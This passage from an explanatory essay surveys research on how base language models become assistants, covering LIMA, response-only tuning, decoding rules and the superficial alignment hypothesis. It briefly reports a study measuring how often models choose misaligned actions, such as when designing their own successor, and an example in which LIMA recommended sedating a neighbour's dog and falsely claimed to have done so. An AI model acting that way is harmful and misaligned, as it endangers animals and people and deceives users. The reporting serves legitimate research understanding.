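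Both groups wanted to turn their base models into conversation partners without teaching them modern habits, so they looked for old texts that resemble requests and responses. Levine and colleagues used etiquette books, letter-writing manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Luo and colleagues built 1,000 examples in which every word of the response had to come from an old source passage or a short list of function words. They added 30 dialogues, half from catechisms and writers such as Lucian and Dickens, and half from parliamentary debates of 1853 to 1864, in which the members' speeches serve as the assistant's replies.

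The catechisms support the objection at the start of this section particularly well. They are long documents in which one speaker asks questions and another answers them all, and printers were producing them centuries before chatbots existed.

Luo and colleagues then asked the base and tuned models "Do you know about the following event?", followed by a description of a historical event and a request to explain it and give the year. The table shows the percentage of events from before each model's cutoff on which the model succeeded. An explanation had to contain correct information that wasn't already in the question.

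| Model and tuning data | Correct explanation, base → tuned | Correct explanation and year, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, 1,000 examples and 30 dialogues | 6.1 → 20.5 | 0.9 → 3.6 |
| TypewriterLM, 287,860 examples | 6.1 → 20.3 | 0.9 → 6.2 |
| talkie | 8.8 → 53.3 | 2.9 → 34.5 |

The small dataset is the most informative. It raised the share of correct explanations by 14 points, or about 83 of the 576 events, and so few examples are unlikely to have covered many of those events. TypewriterLM must have known more than its base version showed when asked a question. This doesn't conflict with the instruction tax on lake areas, because Khalil and Mourad gave their base models lists to complete.

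Even these models aren't entirely free of influence from modern language models. Claude Opus wrote the instructions in Luo and colleagues' small dataset, although people reviewed them, and another language model helped choose the responses. Modern models influenced talkie much more. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its responses during preference training, then trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier, smaller version wrote in listicles after this process. Talkie also knows about the United Nations, which shows that some later text got into its pretraining data.

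Still, tuning on Luo and colleagues' small dataset produced a reasonable assistant. On 376 requests suited to a historical model, a judge preferred the assistant's responses to those of GPT-1900 46.5% of the time. GPT-1900 is a smaller model trained on pre-1900 text and then tuned on responses that modern models wrote freely. A pretrained model can therefore become something like a chatbot even if its pretraining text never mentioned chatbots, though this one needed tuning.

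A more direct test would be to give the untuned TypewriterLM a few sample conversations in the style of its own period, as Askell and colleagues did with modern ones, and count how often it replied and stopped. Families of models with yearly cutoffs would allow another comparison. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists several such families, including ChronoGPT, which has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) uses instruction-tuned versions of ChronoGPT and of a similar family, DatedGPT. If the untuned versions from 2023 and 2024 answered bare questions much more often than those from 2021, text from chatbots would be a likely cause. However, these models have around 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, and may be too weak to answer well whatever their cutoff year.

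### Writing about AI and the assistant that results

Text about chatbots may also affect what kind of assistant a model becomes. In *the void*, nostalgebraist mainly argues that developers began with a badly underspecified assistant character, and that models filled in the gaps partly from what people write about language models. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, agreed with most of the essay in a comment but doubted that writing about possible future alignment problems has a substantial effect. Another commenter read nostalgebraist as making a subtler point, that many different characters would behave well throughout training, and that the text a model was trained on may determine which one it becomes.

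Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by pretraining four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. One was trained on ordinary web text and one on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and made it choose between two actions in situations such as designing its own successor. One of the actions was always misaligned, meaning it went against what the developers or users wanted. There were two sets of questions, and the invented documents covered situations like those in the first set but not the second. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

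| Pretraining text | Situations covered by the new documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that ignored what the options said would score 50%, because Tice and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options. The 45% and 51% are close to that, so they may reflect weak preferences more than bad ones. The documents about well-behaved AI have a much clearer effect, which extends to situations they didn't describe.

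These base models were not clean either, because Tice and colleagues had added a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions and answers late in pretraining to familiarize the models with the test's format.

All four models then received the same post-training, on about two million conversations followed by preference optimisation, but the effect of pretraining lasted. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose pretraining included documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text.

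More surprisingly, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI chose the misaligned action less often after post-training than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can correct a behaviour more easily if the model was trained on many examples of it. Marks and colleagues cite the study as showing that descriptions of malign AI make the tuned assistant more malign, but the opposite happened in this comparison. Tice and colleagues do report that other ways of adding such documents led to lasting increases in misalignment, so Hubinger's doubt seems justified for some training recipes but not all.

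## The smallest changes that make a base model reply

Askell and colleagues turned base models into assistants with a prompt of 14 sample conversations. Other researchers have looked for the smallest change that makes a base model reply. A small change can't teach a model much, so if it works, the model must already have had most of what it needs to reply. The Qwen2.5 base models need no change, since they already reply to every bare question. The experiments below mostly used models that rarely do, such as Llama 2.

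### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, instruction-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples, with no preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. Some developers at the time were using millions of examples. Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, supplied 400 of the 1,000, wikiHow 200, a Reddit forum for short fiction 150, and a collection of language tasks 50. The researchers wrote the other 200 themselves.

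The researchers wanted varied requests but responses in one style, that of a helpful assistant. Each Stack Exchange answer had to score at least 10, be 1,200 to 4,096 characters long, and avoid the first person and references to other answers. When the researchers wrote answers themselves, they often acknowledged the question before answering it.

Crowd workers then compared the tuned model, also called LIMA, with other assistants on 300 requests. They preferred LIMA's response or saw no significant difference in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard, and 65% with OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

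These comparisons don't show how LIMA would do against the assistants of 2026, because the GPT-4 responses date from April 2023 and each test covered a single exchange. They also don't show how much the 1,000 examples added, because the untuned LLaMA wasn't included. A more useful comparison is with Alpaca 65B, which started from the same base model and was tuned on 52,000 examples written by another model. People tended to prefer LIMA, so Alpaca's weaker results weren't due to a lack of examples.

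None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples had a second turn, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues and tuned the base model again, and the new version failed on 1 of 46 turns. This is the clearest before-and-after result. The test was small and the researchers graded it themselves, but the improvement is large, and 30 dialogues can't have covered much of what people talk about.

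As tuning went on, the model's responses improved even though it got worse at predicting held-out text from Stack Exchange. Zhou and colleagues therefore had to choose the final version by looking at its responses.

LIMA still sometimes sounded like a forum member. When a user asked what to slip into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, it recommended a sedative and claimed to have used it on dogs before. The researchers had removed first-person answers from the Stack Exchange examples, so the model may well have learned this voice in pretraining.

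### Which tokens change

If so little tuning is enough, a tuned model's output may be mostly what the base model would have written anyway. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had the tuned Llama-2-7B answer 1,000 requests, always taking its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how highly the base model ranked the tuned model's choice.

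The token the tuned model produced was also the base model's top-ranked token 77.7% of the time, and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However", "sorry" and the "Here" of "Here are some". In an answer about the smallest dog breed, the base model's top-ranked tokens included "Chihuahua" and details of the dog's size. The two models differed most at the start of an answer and less after the first few tokens.

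These percentages make the two models seem more alike than their outputs are. At every position, the base model was continuing an answer that the tuned model had begun, and after "Thank you for asking! The" an answer is the likely continuation. If the base model were writing on its own and chose the tuned model's token with an independent probability of 0.777 at each step, it would match the first 20 tokens only 0.6% of the time (0.777²⁰).

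A small number of changes need not be simple. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* compares this to chess, where a weak program may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, yet it could be very hard to say which moves to change.

### Three sample answers

Lin and colleagues concluded that a suitable prompt might replace tuning. Their prompt has 1,011 tokens, far fewer than Askell and colleagues' 14 conversations, and never changes. It contains a description of a helpful, honest assistant, followed by three questions and answers. They wrote the answers in ChatGPT's style. For example, the answer about renewable energy opens with "Hello! Absolutely", gives a numbered list, and ends by inviting more questions.

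GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. The table gives the averages.

| Base model | Labels for question and answer only | Fixed prompt | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

A prompt with plainer sample answers and no description of the assistant raised Llama-2-7B's score only to 3.18, so the style of the samples probably mattered a lot. Part of this effect comes from the test itself, because one of the six qualities it scored was how engaging a response is. But the score for factual accuracy also rose, from 3.14 to 4.16, even though the prompt could have contained only a few facts relevant to the test questions.

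Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) found a larger gap in a follow-up study, *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* They tried the same prompt on MT-Bench, a benchmark in which each request has a follow-up and a model scores the responses from 1 to 10. They also had access to the base version of GPT-4.

| Model | First request | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, base with fixed prompt | 7.71 | 5.09 |
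| Llama-3-70B, tuned | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4, base with fixed prompt | 7.96 | 5.04 |
| GPT-4, tuned | 8.96 | 9.03 |

The prompt worked fairly well for one exchange but not for two, probably because each of its samples contained only one exchange. Extending the samples to two turns raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, still short of the tuned version's 7.73. LIMA had the same weakness before the 30 dialogues were added to its training data. Adding samples to the prompt stopped helping after 10 to 30.

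Zhao and colleagues also found that some of the prompt's apparent success came from the sampling settings. Lin and colleagues always took the most likely token and applied a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. With these settings, the Mistral-7B-v0.2 base model scored 6.61 on first requests without examples in the prompt and 7.00 with them. The base model was much more sensitive to the choice of settings than its tuned version, which gave good responses under all of them. For this base model, a decent reply was often the most likely continuation, but random sampling could easily miss it.

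### Answers without questions

A sample in a prompt pairs a question with its answer. Zhao and colleagues separated the questions from the answers to see which part matters. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's scores on first requests.

| Samples in the prompt | Three samples | Six samples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 4.48 | 5.10 |
| Answers only | 6.83 | 6.98 |
| Answers moved to the wrong questions | 5.69 | 2.13 |
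| Questions with their own answers | 6.95 | 7.81 |

Showing the model only questions made its replies worse, as expected if a list of questions makes another question likely. With three examples, answers alone worked nearly as well as complete question-answer pairs, but with six they did not. Pairing questions with the wrong answers did serious harm, so the link between question and answer affected the model's replies. The model seems to have already learned that link and to have needed only examples of what answers look like.

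Training a base model on responses alone can also make it reply to requests. John Hewitt, who led the experiments in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, removed the requests from LIMA's examples and trained models on the responses. He wrote in a blog post that he had expected a nonsense model. He and his colleagues tested the result on AlpacaEval, in which a language model picks the better of two responses to the same request. They compared it with the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning on the full examples, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of the time after training on responses alone, and 2.4% of the time with no further training.

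Two simple explanations don't account for the result. About a tenth of the responses begin by restating the request, which could have indirectly taught the model to link requests to responses, but rewriting them made almost no difference. The words "user" and "assistant" in the chat markers could also have helped, but replacing them with A and B lowered the win rate only to 41.8%. The result was much the same for OLMo-7B, whose developers did not intentionally include instruction data in its pretraining.

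This works because base models already tend to rank the right response above a good response to some other request. Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time before tuning and 77.4% after it. Suppose a base model gives the right response a probability of 0.001, a response to something else 0.0001, and another question 0.01. Training on responses might make everything that looks like a response 100 times as likely relative to the rest. The weights are then 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01, and the right response comes first, although the training contained no information about which response is right. (These numbers are invented.)

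An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, independently reached the same result with newer models and human raters. Raters accepted 90% of the responses, averaged over three datasets, from a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained only on responses. When the training responses included refusals, such models also learned to refuse dangerous requests, about as often as models trained on the requests too. A base model can therefore often match refusals to the requests they fit.

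Training on complete pairs still works better when a request makes several demands. Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of the individual requirements in such requests after training on complete pairs and 69% after training on responses alone. In one test, a user asked for physics questions, each followed by bracketed keywords separated by semicolons. The response-only model put the keywords before the questions and separated them with commas.

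### Poems, recipes and chess games

Even training on good general responses is unnecessary. Hewitt and his colleagues tuned models on a single kind of task, such as writing a poem from its title, and then gave them ordinary requests. They again compared the responses with those of models that had ordinary instruction tuning.

| Training data | Win rate, Llama-2-7B | Win rate, OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
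| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 374 short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 school mathematics solutions | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| 571 poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The researchers regard win rates above about 10% as a sign of reasonable responses. When asked how the US states got their names, the model trained on poems explained the names in prose. The recipe model gave a list that began with a hyphen, as all its recipes did. The mathematics model often ended answers on other subjects with four hash signs and a number, as its training solutions did. Only the chess model stuck to its task, replying to almost everything with a game.

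These models learned the narrow style mainly for requests like those in their training data. For other requests, they followed a more general rule, that the text after the marker should carry out the request before it. The model trained on chess may not have learned this rule because its inputs were only the two players' ratings, which are not a request and hardly affect the moves. The researchers suggest another reason, that the model learned the usual openings too firmly because nearly all chess games begin in the same few ways.

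### Three hand-written rules

In the last experiment, the researchers left the weights alone and put no sample answers in the prompt. They wrote a second language model by hand, in about 20 lines of Python, and multiplied its probabilities by those of the Llama-2-7B base model:

$$p_a(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x) \propto e^{\,r(w,\,x)}$$

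Here $w$ is a possible next token, $x$ is the text so far, and $Z(x)$ is the sum of the products over all tokens, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The score $r(w, x)$ comes from three rules. A score of 0 leaves a token's weight unchanged, +1 multiplies it by about 2.7, and −4 divides it by about 55.

1. End the text sooner: after $i$ tokens of the response, the end-of-text token gets a score of $15i/250$.
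2. Change 15 tokens: characters that make up the chat markers get −4, "I" gets −5 and "should" −6, while the exclamation mark and several symbols for lists and headings get +1.
3. Penalise repetition: every token already used gets −1.5.

Imagine that the base model has written 50 tokens about Berlin and has answered the question. The end-of-text token now has a score of 15 × 50/250, or 3. With invented probabilities for the base model, the calculation is:

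| Next token | Base probability | Score | Multiply by | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of text | 0.02 | +3 | 20.1 | 0.402 | 0.58 |
| Left angle bracket, which opens a chat marker | 0.40 | −4 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.01 |
| "Berlin", already used | 0.38 | −1.5 | 0.223 | 0.085 | 0.12 |
| "Tourists", not yet used | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.29 |

The base model would most likely have started a new chat marker, but with the rules it stops. If the same base probabilities had occurred after only 10 tokens, the rules would have given the end of the text a probability of 0.11 and "Tourists" 0.61, so the model would probably have continued.

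Each rule stands in for a conversational norm. The first corresponds to Schegloff and Sacks's rule that a speaker stops once a part of the exchange is complete, and to Grice's maxim of quantity. But the first rule depends only on length, so it would cut off a long recipe and let the model keep writing after a one-word answer.

The penalty on marker characters keeps the model from taking the user's turn. The penalties on words like "I" and "should" make it harder for the model to avoid the question, which the base model often did with strings such as "I don't know". These penalties support the norm that a question gets an answer, but they can conflict with Grice's maxim of quality, since "I don't know" is sometimes the honest reply. The bonus for lists and exclamation marks reflects the style of chatbots more than any norm.

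The repetition penalty also serves the maxim of quantity by pushing the model to add something new. In the published code, the penalty also applies to words in the user's request, though the paper's description mentions only the response. Penalizing those words probably helps, since Lin and colleagues list repeating the question as one of base models' failures.

With all three rules, the base model's win rate against tuned Llama-2-7B rose from 2.4% to 24.4%, about the same as after training on mathematics or poems. Without the first rule it was 10.4%, without the second 16.3%, and without the third 14.3%. The responses were often mediocre. To the question about state names, the model replied with the size and population of the United States, which was on the general subject but didn't answer the question.

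The rules contain no facts and don't specify which response suits which request, so that knowledge must have come from the base model. The prompt helped by putting the words "user" and "assistant" around the request, but the base model won 2.4% of the time with the same prompt and no rules. Hewitt doubts that tuning teaches a model these particular rules, but they show how simple a sufficient change can be. The researchers found them by adjusting the scores on a separate set of 56 requests, with a clear idea of what a reply should look like.

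### Fragile helpfulness

If tuning mainly teaches a form of response, a tuned model might do badly when it can't use that form. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues tested this in *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) with 40 requests for explanations, advice and analysis. They added a sentence such as "Do not use any commas in your response" to the requests and had a judge model compare the responses with and without it. Eight versions of this sentence banned punctuation marks, lists or common words.

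With GPT-4o-mini as judge, comprehensiveness fell by 14% for the tuned Mistral 7B, 23% for Llama 3.1 8B and 40% for Qwen2.5 7B. For Mistral and Llama, banning "the" reduced it nearly as much as banning commas. With GPT-4o as judge, the losses ranged from 17% to 48% across seven tuned models, and ten human raters found similar losses for the first three. The responses lost substance, since they kept only about half of the factual claims in the originals.

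The tuned models could write longer responses without commas or without "the" when Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues let them write freely first and then rewrite the response to obey the ban. Llama kept 96% of the original length this way, compared with 49% when it had to obey the ban from the start. Qwen kept 59%, compared with 13%.

They also tested the base versions of the three models and found no systematic loss. They conclude that instruction tuning makes helpfulness depend on narrow templates. The results for individual bans are less clear. The table gives the change in comprehensiveness, as judged by GPT-4o.

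| Model | All eight bans, base | All eight bans, tuned | Ban on "the", base | Ban on "the", tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −8% | −26% | −23% | −24% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +7% | −48% | +5% | −51% |
| Mistral 7B | −11% | −17% | −24% | −20% |

Under the ban on "the", the Llama and Mistral base models lost about as much as their tuned versions. The base models' averages look better partly because they lost less under other bans, and the Llama base model's responses improved under the ban on lists. The base models' responses were also less comprehensive before any ban, so they had less to lose. Only Qwen shows a strong contrast between base and tuned models on both measures. Each figure for a single ban is based on 40 comparisons.

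The template explanation does fit another result well. Asking Qwen only to leave out opening phrases such as "Certainly!" cut its average response from 448 words to 113. Lin and colleagues had found that tuning changes the first tokens most, and an opening phrase may lead the model into its usual long, structured answer. But someone who asks an assistant to skip such phrases may well want a short answer, and a model that has learned to infer what users want could shorten its response for that reason.

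The same doubt applies to commas, because the prompt asked the models not to use them but the software didn't block them. A tuned model has learned to treat such a request as addressed to it, while a base model may take it as part of the document. Setting the probability of a comma to zero during sampling, without mentioning commas in the prompt, would put both models under the same restriction. If only the tuned model's responses then became thinner, the case that its helpfulness depends on a template would be much stronger.

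## The claim that post-training adds only format

Three hand-written rules or LIMA's 1,000 examples can make a base model behave something like an assistant. Zhou and colleagues generalized from LIMA to what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, meaning post-training, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. In the document-weighing example, this would mean that post-training changes how much weight the model gives each kind of document, but not what it can write in any of them.

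One can set out the argument in three steps:

1. A small intervention is enough to make a base model perform well.
2. A small intervention can't carry much knowledge or skill.
3. The knowledge and skill must therefore have come from pretraining.

Zhou and colleagues predicted that if post-training adds only format, a small set of examples should be enough to train a model to respond well. LIMA, which they trained on 1,000 examples, bore this out. When they checked 50 of its responses by hand, 44 met the request and 25 were excellent. But this supports the hypothesis only if 1,000 examples are too few to teach a model much beyond format.

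### Enough for what?

Step 1 doesn't say what counts as performing well. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested it on tasks with checkable answers, including school mathematics, programming and questions that take several steps to answer. They tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on between 100 and 10,000 examples of each task. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

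$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

If $1/b$ were 0.1, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.26. Such a curve has no plateau, so a small set of examples can't bring the model to its highest accuracy. Actual accuracy must level off eventually, because it can't exceed 100%.

To see what the extra examples changed, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the models' wrong answers by type of error. Errors of style and format stopped falling after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling. They also compared Llama-3-8B tuned on LIMA's examples with the same model tuned on 1,000 examples of the task itself.

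| | LIMA's 1,000 examples | 1,000 examples of the task |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, correct answers | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| School mathematics, responses GPT-4o preferred | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions, correct answers | 21% | 36% |
| Multi-step questions, responses GPT-4o preferred | 20% | 57% |

In mathematics, GPT-4o overwhelmingly preferred the model that was usually wrong, apparently because that model's answers sounded more like a chatbot's. Preference tests like those in which LIMA did well can therefore miss large differences in ability. On the multi-step questions, however, GPT-4o preferred the more accurate model.

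A small intervention is enough for format but not for accuracy. This weakens step 1, but it doesn't show that the later examples taught the model anything new, because they may just have made it use methods from pretraining more reliably.

Most post-training also uses far more text than LIMA did. LIMA's examples come to about 750,000 tokens. The developers of Olmo 3, an openly documented model family, used 45 billion tokens in post-training, 60,000 times as many. Even if LIMA's success shows where the ability to reply comes from, it is little evidence of what the rest of that text adds.

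### Measuring an intervention in bits

Step 2 also needs a way to measure the size of an intervention. Researchers have called interventions small because they use few examples, change few parameters, or change only the prompt, and it isn't obvious how to compare these. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures all three in bits.

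They define a task by its possible inputs, how often each occurs, and a rule for scoring outputs. In school mathematics, an input might be "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?", and the output "five" scores 1. The complexity of a task $T$ at level $\delta$, given a model, is the length of the shortest program that reaches an average score of $\delta$ with access to the model's weights $\theta$:

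$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P} \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

Here $P$ is a program and $P_\theta$ is the same program with access to the weights. $C(T_\delta)$ is the complexity without the weights. The hypothesis is then that for many useful tasks $C(T_\delta)$ is large but $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is small. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled cutoff between small and large, so they plot the best score they can reach at each program length.

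The length of any program that reaches the target score is only an upper bound on this complexity. Proving that no shorter program works would require checking all the shorter ones, but some of them never finish running, and no general method can identify which. The complexity without a model is even harder to estimate, because that would require finding a short program that does school mathematics from scratch. Nobody can therefore calculate how many bits the pretrained model saves.

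The researchers built programs that put examples in the prompt, programs that tuned the model on stored examples, and programs that stored a small set of extra weights. A program's length includes its Python script and data but not standard software libraries. The researchers compressed the stored text with the model itself, so a token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10. Text that the model could already predict therefore adds almost nothing to the length, which mostly reflects what is new to the model.

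If we assume that the base model needs an average of 2 bits to encode each of LIMA's 750,000 training tokens, the dataset contains at most 1.5 million bits of new information, or about 190 kilobytes. That is far too little to hold most of a language model's knowledge, but it could hold some 176,000 birthdays, since each takes only about 8.5 bits once the person's name is given. It could also hold useful methods, since a rule like the one for adding fractions fits in a sentence.

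### What the programs achieved

The models were Olmo 3, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and SmolLM3, with 3 billion. The researchers used versions from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before mid-training, which makes these base models cleaner than many. Without adaptation, they solved 2.6% to 29.6% of the school mathematics problems. IFEval, in the table, tests instruction following.

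| Base model and task | Program length in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B, school mathematics | 4,358 | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B, school mathematics | about 1.2 million | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B, school mathematics | about 5 million | 67.6% (its best) |
| Olmo3-7B, IFEval | about 25 million | 68.5% (its best) |
| SmolLM3, school mathematics | about 50 billion | 58.4% (its best) |

The first row is the best evidence for the hypothesis. A program of 4,358 bits is 545 bytes, about as long as a short paragraph, and most of it is the script. Depending on the method, the scripts for the shortest programs take roughly 2,800 to 3,700 bits, which leaves at most about 1,500 bits for anything to do with mathematics. That seems too few to teach a model to solve word problems, but it is easily enough to show the model that a worked solution comes next.

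The second row provides an answer to Raghavendra and colleagues. Gaining another 6 percentage points took about 275 times as many bits, so quick early progress and slow later progress can belong to the same curve. Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that the original hypothesis was unclear because it named no target score. They accept that some tasks may need a great deal of information at the highest scores, and even their longest programs for Olmo3-32B did little better than 78.4%. Their reply defends a weaker hypothesis, about many tasks at fairly high scores, which is compatible with post-training that teaches a lot at the highest scores.

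The upper bound in the last row is probably more than a thousand times the real complexity. The program in that row contains a complete new set of weights for SmolLM3, whose roughly 3 billion parameters take up about 50 billion bits at 16 bits each. But the mathematics training data compress to about 30 million bits, and a program that stored the data and repeated the training should do about as well.

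The researchers drew the same curves for the post-trained models, whose scores hardly changed with programs longer than 10,000 bits. The pretrained Olmo3-7B had needed millions of bits to reach its best score. They interpret this as post-training surfacing what the model learned in pretraining. However, the program length needed would drop in the same way if post-training had taught the task from scratch, because the program no longer has to contain information that training has put into the weights. The evidence for the hypothesis is how well the base model scores with a short program.

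Another, more specific problem with the drop is that the developers of both model families included training data for school mathematics and IFEval in post-training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain the result, so they also drew curves for translation and for a set of questions about logical inference.

### Why instruction following cost more than mathematics

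The best instruction-following score took five times as many bits as the best mathematics score, even though replying to requests is supposed to be the superficial part. This is partly because of what the test measures. IFEval combines ordinary requests, such as to explain a concept, with rules that a program can check, such as "use only lowercase" or "do not use commas". The score is the average rate at which the model obeys the rules, regardless of how good the explanation is.

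IFEval therefore doesn't measure response intent. A base model that answered a request with four more requests, all in lowercase, would pass the lowercase rule. Even a randomly initialised Olmo3-7B could reach 26.6% with the best program found, presumably because gibberish also breaks few bans on punctuation. The three rules that made Llama-2-7B reply fit in about 20 lines of Python, or perhaps 6,000 bits. With rules that short, a model can reply tolerably without reliably following instructions about form.

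Pretraining may also give a base model less practice at obeying such rules than at arithmetic. Pretraining text contains many worked mathematics problems but few explanations whose writers were forbidden to use commas, and each type of rule requires a different behaviour.

The method of measurement probably adds to the gap. To convey one ban on commas, a program that stores training examples has to store whole responses. In an invented example, a response of 300 tokens at 2 bits each takes 600 bits, nearly all of them for the response's topic rather than the rule. A worked mathematics solution of 100 tokens at half a bit each takes only 50 bits. A program that listed the rules and how to obey them might be much shorter. Both measured figures are upper bounds, and the scores are on different scales, so they don't establish that instruction following is the more complex task.

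### Changing only the last layer

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) distinguishes superficial from deep knowledge by which part of the model must change to add it. A language model first turns the text so far into a list of numbers, and a final output layer then converts that list into a score for each possible next token. Chen, Perin and colleagues count knowledge as superficial if it can be added by changing only the output layer, because the model does all its interpretation of the text before that layer.

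Researchers took Llama 2 base models, kept the earlier layers fixed, and trained the output layer to match the predictions of the tuned Llama 2 Chat models. They used these predictions as the training signal to avoid adding knowledge that the chat models lacked.

| | Base | Base with new output layer | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| School mathematics, 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
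| TruthfulQA, 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| TruthfulQA, 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Unsafe responses to harmful requests, 7B | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsafe responses to harmful requests, 13B | 80% | 0% | 0% |

The output layer alone accounts for all of the improvement in safety, 78% of the improvement on TruthfulQA and 58% of the improvement in mathematics. It also reproduces the tuned model's predictions almost exactly for about the first ten tokens of a response, where Lin and colleagues had found the largest differences between base and tuned models. It matches the tuned model's predictions less closely for later tokens.

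An example from the mathematics test shows how a change of style can improve an answer. The question asks for the cost of several dozen pastries of three kinds. The base model adds the three prices per dozen and ignores the quantities. With the new output layer, it starts with "To find the total cost" and correctly calculates the cost of each kind as $204, $160 and $330, but wrongly adds these up to $894. The tuned model gets the correct total, $694. Chen and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap reflects deeper abilities such as reasoning, and that alignment is therefore not merely superficial.

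Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that superficial knowledge need not be limited to what an output layer can express. In their tests on Olmo3-7B, training only this layer gave long programs and low scores. A prompt can affect every layer without changing any weights, yet few people would call a prompt deep. Conversely, the output layer of Llama-2-7B contains about 131 million numbers, so replacing it isn't a small change when measured in bits.

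The gap is therefore no better evidence of missing knowledge than a failed prompt is, because a different small change might close it.

### Does instruction tuning give new abilities?

In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (January 2025), Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych addressed the third step of the argument by testing whether tuned models can do anything that base models can't. They instruction-tuned 90 models, starting from Llama 2 and Mistral base models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. They then compared the tuned models, given only an instruction, with base models given worked examples.

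Across tasks, the tuned models' scores were correlated with those of the base models given examples. On six tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of unusual tests, the tuned models did better than chance only where the base models with examples did. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning extends what a base model can do without creating fundamentally new capabilities.

The correlation is weak evidence for this, because students' marks before and after a course usually correlate even if everyone learned a lot. The BIG-bench result is more direct, but it covers only six tasks, and the models had no reinforcement learning. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also infer that fears of language models as an existential threat are overstated, which is much more than experiments on models this size can support.

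Post-training can add facts if the data contain them. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after the cutoff date they give for Llama-3-8B. A model they had first tuned on multi-step questions learned these events and used them in its answers better than the base model did. That first tuning had raised the model's score on direct questions about the events from 8% to 32% before it trained on any of them. The tuning data contained no recent news, so this part of the gain must have come from better guesses or better use of older knowledge.

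### Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

Reinforcement learning now makes up a far larger part of post-training than it did when Zhou and colleagues tuned LIMA. A model trained this way learns from its own attempts, so it might discover methods that no training text contains.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving base models more attempts. A measure called pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of this is

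$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

An invented example with two problems shows how the better model can depend on $k$.

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A per attempt | 0.10 | 0.90 |
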